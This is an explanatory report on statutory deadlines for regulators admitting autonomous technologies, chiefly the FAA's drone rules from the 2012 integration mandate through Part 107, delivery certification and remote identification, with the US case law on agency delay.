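# Legislated deadlines for admitting autonomous technologies: drones, driverless vehicles and AI

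## How a legislature sets a date for a regulator, and what follows when it is missed

In a 2024 law, Congress gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until December 7, 2026 to issue a rule that would let drones fly routinely beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where their operators cannot see them. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the draft had been with White House reviewers since July 10, and that the FAA had already missed the law's earlier deadline for publishing a proposal.

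A statutory deadline is a date or time limit for agency action set in the law itself. Legislatures have used dates in law to bring drones, driverless cars and driverless trucks into ordinary use, and some lawmakers want to do the same for AI systems. Legislatures have set such dates for much longer in environmental, drug and financial regulation, and most of the court decisions on late agencies come from those fields.

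### Why the machine has to wait

Most safety rules for vehicles and aircraft assume that a person is in charge and can see. Rupprecht Law, a US law firm's drone site, lists the provisions that hinder flying a drone out of sight, including a line-of-sight requirement in the FAA's rules for small drones and a general flight rule that pilots watch for and avoid other aircraft. An operator needs a waiver to depart from either, and a waiver of the line-of-sight requirement cannot cover carrying other people's goods for pay, so operators cannot use one for parcel delivery. US vehicle standards similarly describe a brake worked by the driver's foot and mirrors for the driver to look in.

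Until an agency acts, the use of an autonomous technology is usually prohibited or approved one applicant at a time. The trade site DRONELIFE (2024) called the case-by-case system for flying drones out of the operator's sight "cumbersome" and a general rule the industry's "Holy Grail". Most new products can be sold without a regulator's permission, but makers of these technologies have to wait for it, so they ask legislatures to set deadlines.

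### Four kinds of date

A rule deadline is a statutory deadline for issuing a general rule, such as the one for drones. The U.S. Code section *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems* gave the FAA four months from May 16, 2024 to publish a proposed rule, and 16 months from publication to issue the final rule, so a late proposal also delays the final deadline. If the FAA had published on time, the final rule would have been due in January 2026.

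A decision limit applies to a single applicant's request. For example, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to process each application to sell a generic drug.

Under deemed approval, a request counts as granted if the agency does not answer by the deadline. Section 10 of the US Communications Act, for example, lets a telephone company's petition for relief from a rule take effect unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) denies it within a year, or within a year and 90 days if the commission extends the period.

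For general rules, the counterpart of deemed approval is what US lawyers call a hammer provision, a default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. *Agency Delay* (2018), a Congressional Research Service legal guide for members of Congress, gives two examples with opposite defaults. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become binding if the agency had not finished the final ones within 24 months. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to regulate them in time. For a technology awaiting admission, whether the default is the proposed rules or a ban probably matters more than the date.

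The remaining device is to write the permission or requirement into the statute itself, so that it applies from a set date whether or not the regulator is ready. That date can still slip if someone has the power to move it. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) recounts the history of the REAL ID Act of 2005, which told federal agencies to refuse identity cards that did not meet new standards. The first compliance date was in 2008, but enforcement was postponed repeatedly, eventually to May 7, 2025.

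Deadlines in executive orders differ from those in statutes, although news reports often confuse the two. Mastrodimos (2023) distinguishes deadlines set by statutes, presidents, courts and the agencies themselves. A president can cancel a presidential deadline as easily as set it, and an executive order usually includes a clause denying outsiders any right to sue over the order. For example, a 2019 order gave agencies a deadline for writing rules about their guidance documents, and the next president revoked the order in January 2021.

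### Where the time goes in a US rulemaking

Much of the work on a rule comes before the public sees a draft. For the drone rule, the FAA convened a committee of outside members, whose final report, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Aviation Rulemaking Committee*, is dated March 10, 2022. The FAA published its proposal almost three and a half years later. Before publishing a proposal, agency staff have to turn recommendations into legal text and estimate costs and benefits. If the rule is significant, they must also send the draft to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review.

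The agency then publishes the proposed rule and invites public comments. The drone proposal ran to 647 pages and opened a 60-day comment period, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Reading the comments, answering the substantial ones and revising the draft takes far longer than 60 days, and the agency risks a lawsuit over the finished rule if it rushes this work. Sometimes it has to ask for comments again. In January 2026 the FAA's notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened comments on two linked matters, the devices that aircraft use to broadcast their position and the rules on which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft without such a device would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances. The agency could hardly have settled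 that safety dispute by working faster.

OIRA also reviews the final draft. A 1993 executive order normally limits the review to 90 days, extendable to 120, although the agency can ask for longer. Some reviews exceed these limits. Farber and O'Connell (2014) describe food safety rules that were at OIRA for about a year; the statutory date passed, and a court set new deadlines. By December 3 the drone rule had been at OIRA for 146 days. The statutory deadline binds the FAA, but the agency has little control over this last stage.

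In the last step, the agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments. The rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it has large economic effects, so a rule issued on the day of the deadline would not ordinarily admit the technology until at least a month afterward.

The whole rulemaking process takes one to two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a study for the R Street Institute think tank, puts the time from proposal to final rule alone at 500 to 600 days. Congress gave the FAA about 487 days for a contested rule. Congress can exempt a rule from the public comment stage, and agencies facing a tight deadline sometimes claim "good cause" to skip it, which courts have allowed where the deadline was very close and the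 statute complicated. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines are associated with agencies issuing rules before public comment.

### What a missed date costs the agency

Unless the law contains a hammer provision or a deemed approval, nothing happens automatically when the date passes. Members of Congress may write letters, hold hearings or threaten the regulator's budget, but beyond that, someone has to sue to enforce the deadline.

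Lawsuits over missed deadlines rely on section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how US agencies work, which tells courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The plaintiff must be someone the delay harms, and Congress itself generally cannot sue. The action must also be a specific one that the agency has a duty to take, so the statute's wording matters a great deal. In a case about overfished river herring, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a claim of delay because the statute said the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a plan. The drone law, by contrast, says the FAA "shall issue" a final rule.

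Most courts decide whether an agency has delayed unreasonably by using six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC), a 1984 D.C. Circuit decision about alleged overcharging by AT&T. An agency's pace must follow a "rule of reason", and a timetable in the statute can help define what is reasonable. Delay is less tolerable where health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation. The court also considers how speeding up the task would affect the agency's other work, and whose interests the delay harms. It need not find bad faith to call a delay unreasonable. In TRAC, the court applied these factors and held that the FCC's five years of inaction did not justify an order.

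Under the health factor, courts have been readiest to step in when delay leaves people exposed to a known danger. One court, for example, ordered a regulator to propose a rule within 30 days on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas found in workplaces. A drone company that is losing business has a weaker claim under this factor, unless it can persuade a judge that its drones would prevent deaths.

A statutory deadline helps a plaintiff who sues an agency for delay, but how much depends on the court. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), a case about protection for an endangered minnow, the Tenth Circuit read "shall" as mandatory and held that a judge must order an agency to act once it has missed a firm date. The Ninth Circuit agrees. The D.C. Circuit still weighs several factors, including the missed date. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly broken the 180-day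 limit for generic drugs, but the court refused to order it to act. The FDA was late on other firms' applications too, so an order would only have moved Barr to the front of the queue and delayed the others. This reasoning applies better to deadlines for deciding individual applications than to deadlines for issuing rules, because a general rule admits all applicants at once, though writing it still takes staff whom other rules need.

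Gavoor and Platt (2025) argue in *Agency Delay and the Courts* that they think the TRAC factors are so malleable that courts should replace them with a closer look at agency operations, congressional deadlines and the effects on regulated parties. In February 2026, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether judges should use the factors or simply apply the statute's text.

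A plaintiff who wins a suit over a missed deadline gets little more than a new deadline set by a judge. The court can order the agency to issue a rule but cannot dictate its content, and courts very rarely fine officials or hold them in contempt.

An agency that misses a deadline normally keeps its authority to act. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Secretary of Labor had failed to rule within 120 days on whether a county had misspent federal job-training money, and the county argued that the power to recover it had lapsed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the word "shall" next to a date was not enough to end the power, especially where important public rights were at stake and milder remedies existed. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the Court took the same view of late decisions assigning retired miners to the coal companies that would pay for their benefits. *Statutory Deadlines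 for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) argues that it would make no sense to punish someone for putting off an unwanted task by forbidding them to do it. If lateness ended an agency's authority, an FAA that missed the deadline for a drone rule could never issue it, which would badly hurt the drone industry.

An open question is whether a late rule can apply retroactively from the date the agency missed. *Going Back in Time* (Schmitter, 2013) examined this question after the EPA failed to issue renewable fuel rules due in 2008.

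### The arguments for and against

The main argument for legislated deadlines is that regulators are blamed more for accidents than for delay. If the FAA admits a drone that later hits a helicopter, its officials will have to explain themselves to Congress. If it takes three more years to finish the rule, the harm falls on people who mostly won't connect it with the FAA, such as a worker hurt climbing a tower that a drone could have inspected. Officials therefore have reason to ask for more evidence than the public would want. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics among the uses waiting on the drone rule. A deadline in law makes the delay visible and gives someone grounds to sue. It also lets firms plan, and it counters less defensible causes of delay, such as mismanagement or pressure from incumbents.

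The blame argument explains why an agency might be too slow, but it does not show that any particular agency is. A well-organised industry can make delay quite painful for a regulator even without a statutory deadline.

Opponents of deadlines point out that legislators pick the date but know less than the agency about the work. After the 2008 financial crisis, as Wu recounts, Congress required more than 400 financial rules within a year, and several of the regulators and legislators involved said the time was too short. An agency in a hurry may skip consultation or analysis. It may also meet the date with a narrow rule that permits very little, and a court can do nothing about that if the rule meets the statute's terms. Congress can guard against this by listing what the rule must contain. Under the drone law, the rule must include acceptable levels of risk, standards for operators and a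 process for approving aircraft, and the FAA must consider how poorly hot air balloons manoeuvre.

A deadline also takes staff away from rules that have none, and those rules may save more lives. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study which found that hammers did make an agency act, but also led it to neglect other duties, leave decisions to junior staff and spend too little time on some scientific questions. Wu would rather have courts reward punctuality by reviewing on-time rules less strictly, but concedes that agencies might then make worse choices.

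I think the quarrel turns mostly on why the agency is slow.

A deadline makes an agency give priority to a draft that has been waiting. But if nobody yet knows how a drone should detect a small plane that carries no transmitter, the agency must either miss the deadline or guess. The drone rule seems to have some of both problems. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

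### Two tests

Timeliness is the easier test to apply. It means checking whether the agency did what the law required by the deadline and, if not, how late it was. The law's description of the required act needs careful reading, because a proposal does not satisfy a deadline for a final rule, and a plan or pilot project does not satisfy a duty to let machines operate.

Assessing the quality of the resulting safety rule takes more judgement. A good rule covers the operations that the legislature wanted to admit, sets conditions that the agency can justify with evidence, and does not soon need correcting through a court case, a recall or a rewrite. For a decision limit, the same test applies to the conditions attached to the approval. Accident records are also relevant, but only when compared with the amount of flying or driving that the rule allowed, since a rule that lets nobody operate will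 produce no accidents.

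## The 2012 US law to integrate drones into the airspace by September 2015

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act became law on February 14, 2012. Seventeen of its provisions set deadlines related to drones. The best known was September 30, 2015, when most people thought Congress had ordered drones to be integrated into the airspace, but they were not integrated by that date.

When Congress passed the Act, a US business had almost no lawful way to fly a drone for money. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so the drone needed an airworthiness certificate and its operator a pilot's licence, under rules written for aircraft with people on board. Even two years later, private operators held only 20 certificates, against about 300 authorisations for government agencies, according to *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), an audit by the Office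 of Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

### What each date required

Sections 332 to 334 of the Act contain most of the duties, and their text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012). Section 332 gave the Secretary of Transportation 270 days to write a comprehensive plan to "safely accelerate" the integration of civil drones into the airspace, and a year to send the plan to Congress and publish a five-year roadmap. The FAA had 180 days to set up a programme at six test ranges for research flights, and another 180 days to start a project at one of them.

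The deadlines for two rules ran from the date the Secretary sent the plan to Congress, not from the date of the Act. Within 18 months, the Secretary had to publish a final rule for small drones (those under 55 pounds) and a proposed rule to carry out the plan's recommendations. The final version of the second rule was due 16 months after the proposal. A late plan therefore lawfully delayed both rules, much as a late proposal delays the final rule under the 2024 drone law.

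Congress wrote that the FAA's plan "shall provide for the safe integration" of civil drones as soon as practicable, but not later than September 30, 2015. Read strictly, this required the FAA only to write a plan with that date in it. The legislators who merged the House and Senate bills added to the confusion in their explanatory statement, which gave 2015 as the deadline for developing the plan itself, even though the law allowed only 270 days for that. Almost everyone else, including the Inspector General, read the date as an order to complete integration by then.

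A suit over the delay would have needed a specific duty to enforce. The Act does not define "safe integration", and the FAA would probably have had a good defense once it had delivered its plan.

Section 333 gave the Secretary 180 days to decide whether some drones could fly safely before the plan and the rules were ready. The Secretary had to consider their size, weight, speed and capability, their nearness to airports and populated areas, and whether they stayed within the operator's sight. If some could fly safely, the Secretary had to set requirements for them and could let them fly without an airworthiness certificate.

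Section 334 covered drones flown by government bodies. It gave the FAA 90 days to sign agreements that would simplify approvals for these drones, and the agreements had to require a decision on each application within 60 business days. Section 336 barred the FAA from writing new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a national club's safety guidelines.

### Due dates and actual dates

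*FAA's Progress and Challenges in Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hampton, 2014), testimony to a House subcommittee by the official in charge of the aviation audits, lists due and completion dates for the nine duties the FAA had finished by December 2014. The table adds the small-drone rule and the September 2015 date.

| Duty | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements to simplify approvals for government drones | May 14, 2012 | March 4, 2013 | almost 10 months |
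| Programme at six test ranges | August 12, 2012 | December 30, 2013 | 16½ months |
| Plan for small drones in the Arctic | August 12, 2012 | November 1, 2012 | under 3 months |
| Decision on drones that could fly before the rules (section 333) | August 12, 2012 | July 19, 2013 | 11 months |
| Guidance on government drones | November 10, 2012 | January 22, 2013 | 2½ months |
| Comprehensive plan | November 10, 2012 | September 2013 | about 10 months |
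| Plan sent to Congress | February 14, 2013 | November 6, 2013 | almost 9 months |
| Five-year roadmap | February 14, 2013 | November 7, 2013 | almost 9 months |
| First project at a test range | February 14, 2013 | April 2014 | about 14 months |
| Final rule for small drones | August 14, 2014, or May 6, 2015 | June 28, 2016 | 22½ months, or almost 14 |
| Safe integration of civil drones | September 30, 2015 | not complete in December 2026 | over 11 years |

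The small-drone rule has two due dates because the Inspector General's office counted 18 months from the day the plan was due. Under the Act, the 18 months run from the day the Secretary sent the plan, so the rule was due in May 2015.

Some of the completion dates make the FAA look more punctual than it was. The auditors accepted July 2013 as the date of the section 333 decision because the FAA had by then certified two drone models, the ScanEagle and the Puma, for flights in the Arctic. But the FAA certified them under an older rule for converting surplus military aircraft. It granted its first exemption under section 333 on September 25, 2014, more than two years after the due date.

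Congress had set a deadline for a proposed rule to carry out the plan's recommendations. Hampton reported that the plan contained no specific recommendations, only a national objective to amend the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft.

### What the 2014 audit found

By the June 2014 audit, the FAA had completed nine of the 17 provisions, most of them late, and was behind schedule on the other eight. The auditors did not think more effort alone would have prevented the delays, because two technical problems remained unsolved.

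Experts told the auditors that the most pressing obstacle was detecting and avoiding other aircraft. A drone has no pilot on board to see them, and no mature technology could find them and steer around them automatically. The FAA had worked with an industry standards committee for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards.

The other was the lost link, which occurs when the radio or satellite connection between the operator and the drone fails. In August 2010 a software fault caused the Navy to lose contact with a helicopter drone, which flew into the restricted airspace around Washington, DC. In another incident, a drone at 20,000 feet lost its link for several minutes and descended 1,000 feet without permission from air traffic control.

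The third gap was in data, and management was more to blame for this one. The FAA required government operators to report incidents but had no way of checking that they did. It had asked the Department of Defense, the largest user of drones, for its extensive operating records almost two years earlier but still did not have them, partly because the two agencies had not settled who would pay for retrieving them. The FAA had finished only two of 12 planned safety assessments for different kinds of airspace. In its own simulation of traffic at small and medium-sized airports, adding four drones increased controllers' workload and led to more aborted landings.

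These obstacles explain the delay for large drones sharing the sky with airliners, but much less of the delay for a camera drone that stays low and in sight of its operator, who can watch for other aircraft. The FAA had planned to propose a small-drone rule in June 2011, eight months before the Act became law, and had still not done so three years later. Its officials told the auditors that privacy concerns were the main cause of the recent delay. Congress had added to the work by ordering a study of drones and privacy in its 2014 spending law. White House reviewers had also demanded substantial changes to the roadmap.

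In its reply to the audit, the FAA agreed with all 11 recommendations but disputed the auditors' reading of the law. It said the Act required "safe – not full – integration" by September 2015, and that drones had to be introduced gradually.

### Exemptions in place of a rule

The FAA began taking petitions under section 333 in May 2014, according to Robohub's *1,407 FAA exemptions for UAS* (2015). UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is the official term for a drone and its controls. A business that wanted to fly had to describe its planned operation and its drone's make and model, list the regulations it wanted relief from, and argue that this relief would not harm safety. Contractors checked the petition against a list, the FAA's rulemaking staff reviewed it, and the head of the division that oversees flight operations signed it. Successful applicants also received a blanket authorisation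 to fly below 200 feet anywhere in the country except near airports. The FAA raised this ceiling to 400 feet in March 2016.

At first the FAA examined each petition at length, taking as long as 215 days. By December 3, 2014 it had received 159 petitions and approved seven, all from film companies. In 2015 it introduced "summary grants", a template for petitions that closely resembled ones it had already approved. Monthly approvals rose from 34 in March 2015 to 314 in May, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), a second audit of the programme. Total approvals reached 1,000 around the end of July and 1,407 by September 1, out of 2,650 petitions. There were about 1,700 to 1,800 when the September deadline passed, and more than 5,500 by the summer of 2016.

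Besides waiting for a decision, many applicants hired lawyers to prepare and file the petition. Section 333 did not let the FAA waive the requirement for a pilot's licence. The sport pilot licence, the most basic one that qualified, takes 20 hours of flight time in a crewed aircraft, and a private licence takes 40. The FAA later conceded that this training brought no significant safety benefit, because it did not teach people how to handle a lost link or watch for traffic from the ground. An exemption also covered only the uses named in the petition. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Drone Exemptions Database* notes, for example, that a firm with permission to photograph houses for estate agents could not use the same drone to survey land for an oil company. Small firms bore most of this burden, since they made up 84% of the approved companies in Robohub's count.

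The FAA sped up its approvals but did not check, before or after granting them, whether operators met the conditions. In 2016, auditors found exemption holders who flew without the required licence, and one who flew a mile from a major airport and told the FAA that he had not read and understood his exemption. The FAA often did not know where its approved operators were, because the address on file could be that of the lawyer who had filed the petition. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in a single month.

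Exemption holders had to send monthly flight reports to the FAA's air traffic arm, but the reports did not routinely reach the safety inspectors, who would have found them useful. One holder's reports showed illegal night flights for four months before a complaint led an inspector to request them.

By 2015 the FAA was applying one set of conditions to thousands of operators through individual exemptions. The exemptions worked like a general rule, but with more paperwork and no knowledge test to check that operators understood the conditions.

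### September 30, 2015

The industry complained that exemptions had become a substitute for the rule. In a letter quoted in eWeek's *FAA Criticized for Missing Deadline for Setting Drone Rules*, companies acknowledged that the FAA had reached some milestones, but wrote that it had not finished even the small-drone rule, "let alone" the full integration that Congress had contemplated. They said the large number of petitions showed "the immediate need for a regulatory framework". The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, a trade group, studied the first 1,000 exemptions and saw "a commercial market waiting to be unleashed", according to Nextgov's *FAA drone deadline looms as apps bloom* (2015).

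*FAA misses deadline for integration of civil drones into National Airspace Systems*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, pointed out that news organisations still did not know when they could use drones for reporting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the FAA to obtain privacy rules for commercial drones, objected in *FAA Misses Deadline on Drones Regs, Also Ignores Privacy* (2015) that exemptions were multiplying while privacy concerns grew. The FAA could not have satisfied both the privacy group and the drone companies by the same date.

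An FAA spokesperson told McNabb (2015), in *FAA Misses Drone Regulation Deadline*, that "our main, overriding goal is safety" and that the agency was still reading more than 4,500 comments on its proposal. According to Vegetable Growers News' *Deadline for integrating unmanned aerial systems into U.S. commercial airspace passes* (2015), the FAA's website said that "safe integration will be incremental" and that Congress had told the agency to come up with a plan for safe integration by September 30, 2015. The agency's defence now rested on the word "plan" rather than "safe", as it had in 2014. The new defence is legally stronger, but it means that Congress set a deadline only for the plan.

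### The small-drone rule of June 2016

The FAA had published its proposed rule in February 2015. It issued the final version, known as Part 107 after its place in the aviation regulations, in June 2016, and it took effect on August 29. The main limits, as set out in the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), are these:

- The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, including its cargo, and fly no faster than 100 miles per hour.
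- The operator, or an observer working with the operator, must keep it in sight without binoculars or a camera feed.
- It may fly only in daylight, or in twilight with anti-collision lights.
- It must stay within 400 feet of the ground, or within 400 feet of a structure if it goes higher.
- It may not fly over people who are not taking part, unless they are under a roof or inside a stationary vehicle.
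- It needs permission from air traffic control to enter the controlled airspace around airports.
- One person may fly only one drone at a time.

In return, the FAA dropped the requirements for an airworthiness certificate and an ordinary pilot's licence. Operators aged 16 or over could qualify by passing a written test and a security check, at an estimated cost of $150. They had to report any accident that caused serious injury, loss of consciousness or at least $500 of property damage.

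A small drone is much lighter than an ordinary light aircraft, which weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off, so it is far less dangerous to people below if it falls. The limits addressed the two remaining dangers, hitting other aircraft and losing the link to the operator. The FAA (2015) had noted in its proposal that the equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft was too large and heavy for a small drone, so people would have to watch for other aircraft by eye. The line-of-sight limit also keeps the drone near its operator, which reduces the area where it could come down if the link failed.

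In response to the comments, the FAA lowered the proposed 500-foot ceiling, allowed twilight flights, and reduced the minimum age from 17. More importantly, it added a waiver that lets an operator depart from most of the limits by showing that a particular flight would be safe. A waiver application looks much like the old section 333 petition. By April 2017 the FAA had received more than 1,000 requests for relief from the basic limits and had granted more than 300, according to AIN's *DOT IG Auditing FAA Drone Operation Waivers* (2017). The FAA still approved some flights case by case, but these were fewer and more unusual than before.

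### The early safety record

Most public discussion of drone safety in these years relied on sightings, meaning reports from pilots and others who believed they had seen a drone where it should not be. Sightings rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015, and had passed 100 a month by March 2016. The 2016 auditors analysed 1,411 of them. In 71%, the drone was at or above 400 feet, the ceiling for approved civil flights, and in 21% it was within 500 feet of the aircraft. In 4%, about 56 cases, a pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss.

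The FAA had not verified any of these reports, and pilots who see a small object for a second from a moving cockpit cannot easily identify it or judge its distance. Reports can also increase because pilots have started looking for drones. Drones had become more common too. Owners made more than 500,000 registrations in the year after registration began in December 2015, and almost 800,000 by April 2017. But registrations do not show how often owners fly, so no one could calculate the number of sightings per drone flight.

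Confirmed collisions were far rarer. In the best-known US case, a hobbyist's drone struck an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York, in September 2017. The helicopter landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, found that the operator had deliberately flown the drone out of sight and so could not see the helicopter.

A single collision does not show that the risk was small, because a bad one could do great harm. In 2016 the FAA did not yet know what would happen if an airliner's engine sucked in a small drone, and it was still studying what a drone would do to an airliner it hit.

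Sightings and collisions also say little about how well the FAA had chosen its conditions, because the reports rarely identified the operator. The auditors thought that many violations came from people with no authorisation at all, and hobbyists who flew under club guidelines were outside the FAA's rulemaking power because of section 336. The Staten Island flight broke the rule on keeping a drone in sight, so a stricter rule for businesses would not have prevented it. By April 2016 the agency had opened only 30 enforcement cases and collected $22,805 in penalties, while sending at least 625 letters to educate offenders. It could seldom find out who had been flying. (Later laws dealt with this by requiring drones to identify themselves remotely.)

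A better measure would have compared accidents with hours flown under Part 107 or an exemption. The monthly reports from exemption holders could have supplied some of the data, but the FAA did not routinely analyse them. Its inspectors' database had no standard way of entering drone incidents and grouped them with staff training and meetings.

### A workable first rule, or only the easiest flights

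Part 107 can be seen as a success for the deadline. Within a year of the September 2015 date, anyone who passed a $150 test could do drone work that had recently required a petition and a pilot's licence. The rule covered bridge and power-line inspection, crop monitoring, photography and some rescue work, and the FAA estimated its net benefit over five years at between $733 million and $9 billion. The range is wide because it is based on two very different forecasts of drone sales, so it is safest to conclude only that the benefit was positive.

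It is hard to show that the deadline caused any of this. The FAA had been trying to bring small drones into the airspace since 2008 and had scheduled its proposal for 2011. It took 491 days from proposal to final rule, slightly less than the 500 to 600 that Atherley found to be usual. Nearly all the delay came before the proposal, which appeared after the final rule was already due by the Inspector General's count. In August 2015 the agency was aiming to finish by June 2016, according to Faegre Drinker's *FAA Approves 1000th Authorization for Commercial Use of Drones*, and it met that self-imposed target.

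Section 333 of the law probably did more than the deadlines to integrate drones. The FAA named it as the main legal authority for Part 107 because it let the agency not require airworthiness certificates. Otherwise, each small drone would have had to go through a certification process meant for crewed aircraft. The deadlines may still have helped by giving auditors something to measure progress against. The chairs of the aviation committees asked for the 2014 audit, and Hampton testified about the missed deadlines ten weeks before the FAA published its proposed rule. It is unclear how much that pressure achieved.

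The FAA itself said it had limited the rule to the operations "posing the least amount of risk" in order to finish quickly. It left larger drones and flights beyond the operator's sight to later rules. In Compliance's *FAA Releases Rules for Commercial Drones* quotes the agency's administrator, Michael Huerta, as saying, "This is just our first step." Amazon, which wanted to deliver parcels by drone, objected that this approach would also postpone the benefits of the excluded operations.

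Read literally, the law ordered a small-drone rule for drones "to the extent" that they did not qualify under section 333, but the FAA issued a rule for drones that did qualify. This mismatch seems to have received little attention, perhaps because businesses wanted any rule they could get.

The FAA had reasons to start with the easier flights. Congress had asked for a "phased-in approach" in the plan. The detection equipment needed for harder flights did not exist at a usable size, and waiting for it would have held back thousands of bridge inspectors and photographers without improving safety. Qualcomm, Google and the airlines' trade association all supported going in steps, and some of them urged speed. Some critics also wanted more caution. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations thought it a mistake to accept a lower level of safety "in the name of expedience" and wanted one framework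 that could cover drones of every size.

The FAA's choice was sensible, but it fell short of what Congress had promised for 2015 and left the harder flights with no date. The 5,500 exemptions are not enough to judge how much that mattered. Most were for flights like those Part 107 allowed, but firms asked for what they thought they could get, so the petitions understate demand for more ambitious flights.

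Taylor (2015) warned in *FAA's Proposed Rule*, a comment from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, that rules issued in steps would struggle to keep up with the technology. The Center suggested that the FAA set regular deadlines for the later rules. The agency answered by pointing to its plan and its roadmap. Its officials had already told auditors that the dates in those documents were "targets" and not "commitments". The FAA proposed allowing routine flights over people in February 2019, almost three years after Part 107, and presented this as the next step in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2019).

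In 2018 Congress moved the 2012 law's drone integration provisions into the U.S. Code. It kept the original dates for the plan, the roadmap and safe integration, though the last of them, September 2015, had passed three years earlier.

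## The 2016 and 2018 US drone laws: dates to permit and dates to protect

The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 5, 2018, which copied those expired dates into the U.S. Code, also set new ones. It gave the FAA a year to let small drones carry goods for payment. It renewed an order from the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of July 15, 2016, to create a way of closing the airspace over refineries, amusement parks and similar sites. The 2016 law also called for remote identification, by which a drone broadcasts its identity and location.

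The delivery deadline was a date to permit, and the other two were dates to protect. Because Congress gave all three jobs to the FAA within about two years, it is fair to ask whether the agency was slower to protect than to permit.

### Paid deliveries

Section 44808 of the U.S. Code required the FAA to "update existing regulations" by October 5, 2019, so that small drones could carry property for pay. The new requirements had to match the risk a particular drone posed to other aircraft and people below. They also had to address airworthiness, operators' qualifications and the views of state, local and tribal officials on deliveries in their communities.

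The FAA had not finished such a rule by December 2026. Part 107's line-of-sight waivers do not cover parcel delivery, so a firm that wanted to deliver beyond its operator's sight had to become an air carrier under Part 135, the rules for charter flights and air taxis. In the same section, Congress let firms apply through the existing processes until the FAA completed the new rule.

According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, a delivery company must go through all five phases of air-carrier certification and obtain an exemption or waiver to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. It must also place its distribution hubs where local zoning rules allow, and the FAA's environmental review involves the public.

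The first approval came before the deadline, with the FAA (2019) announcing on April 23, 2019, that it had certified Wing Aviation, owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Wing could then begin deliveries in Blacksburg, Virginia, but its certificate covered only one pilot flying one drone at a time, according to the law firm Wiley's *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. On October 1, four days before the new rule was due, the FAA (2019) announced that UPS Flight Forward had received the broader standard certificate. On the day it was certified, UPS flew medical supplies across a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina, beyond the operator's sight.

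The FAA issued its fifth standard certificate on January 27, 2023, to Causey Aviation Unmanned, according to its *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*. The agency said it had used the lessons from those five to make the process more routine for later applicants. It had taken more than three years to issue the five certificates, whereas it had granted thousands of section 333 exemptions in two years.

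Strictly speaking, the FAA missed this deadline, because it certified a handful of companies without updating the regulations. In practice, the delay held back firms that could not afford to become airlines, while a few well-funded firms started work. Congress also extended the older exemption power, by then held under section 333's successor, four times between September 2023 and May 2024, finally to September 30, 2033.

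The general rule may still come from the FAA's proposal for flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists package delivery among the operations the proposal would allow, at or below 400 feet and from sites with controlled access.

### Remote identification

Section 2202 of the 2016 law required the FAA to bring industry together to agree on technical standards. The agency had to consult RTCA, a body that writes aviation standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had until July 15, 2017 to report to Congress on any standards, and then a year from its report to issue "regulations or guidance, as appropriate". If it had reported on the last permitted day, the regulations or guidance would have been due by July 15, 2018.

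That duty was loose because a late report would have pushed back the second date, guidance would have satisfied the duty as well as a rule, and it applied only to standards that industry had developed.

The FAA published its final rule on January 15, 2021, two and a half years after July 2018. Under the rule, a drone in flight broadcasts an identification number and its position by radio, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick them up. The FAA can match the number to its registration records. Operators had until September 16, 2023 to comply, but the FAA held off enforcement until March 16, 2024, more than seven and a half years after Congress first asked for the system.

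Congress caused part of the delay. Section 336 of the 2012 law still barred the FAA from making new rules for club hobbyists. On May 19, 2017, the D.C. Circuit relied on that section in *Taylor v. Huerta* to strike down the FAA's registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. Courts would probably have struck down an identification rule that covered the same hobbyists. Congress restored registration in December 2017 but did not repeal section 336 until October 5, 2018, almost three months after the identification rule was due. The FAA could have written a rule for commercial drones alone, but that rule would have missed many of the people police most needed to identify.

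### Closing the airspace over critical sites

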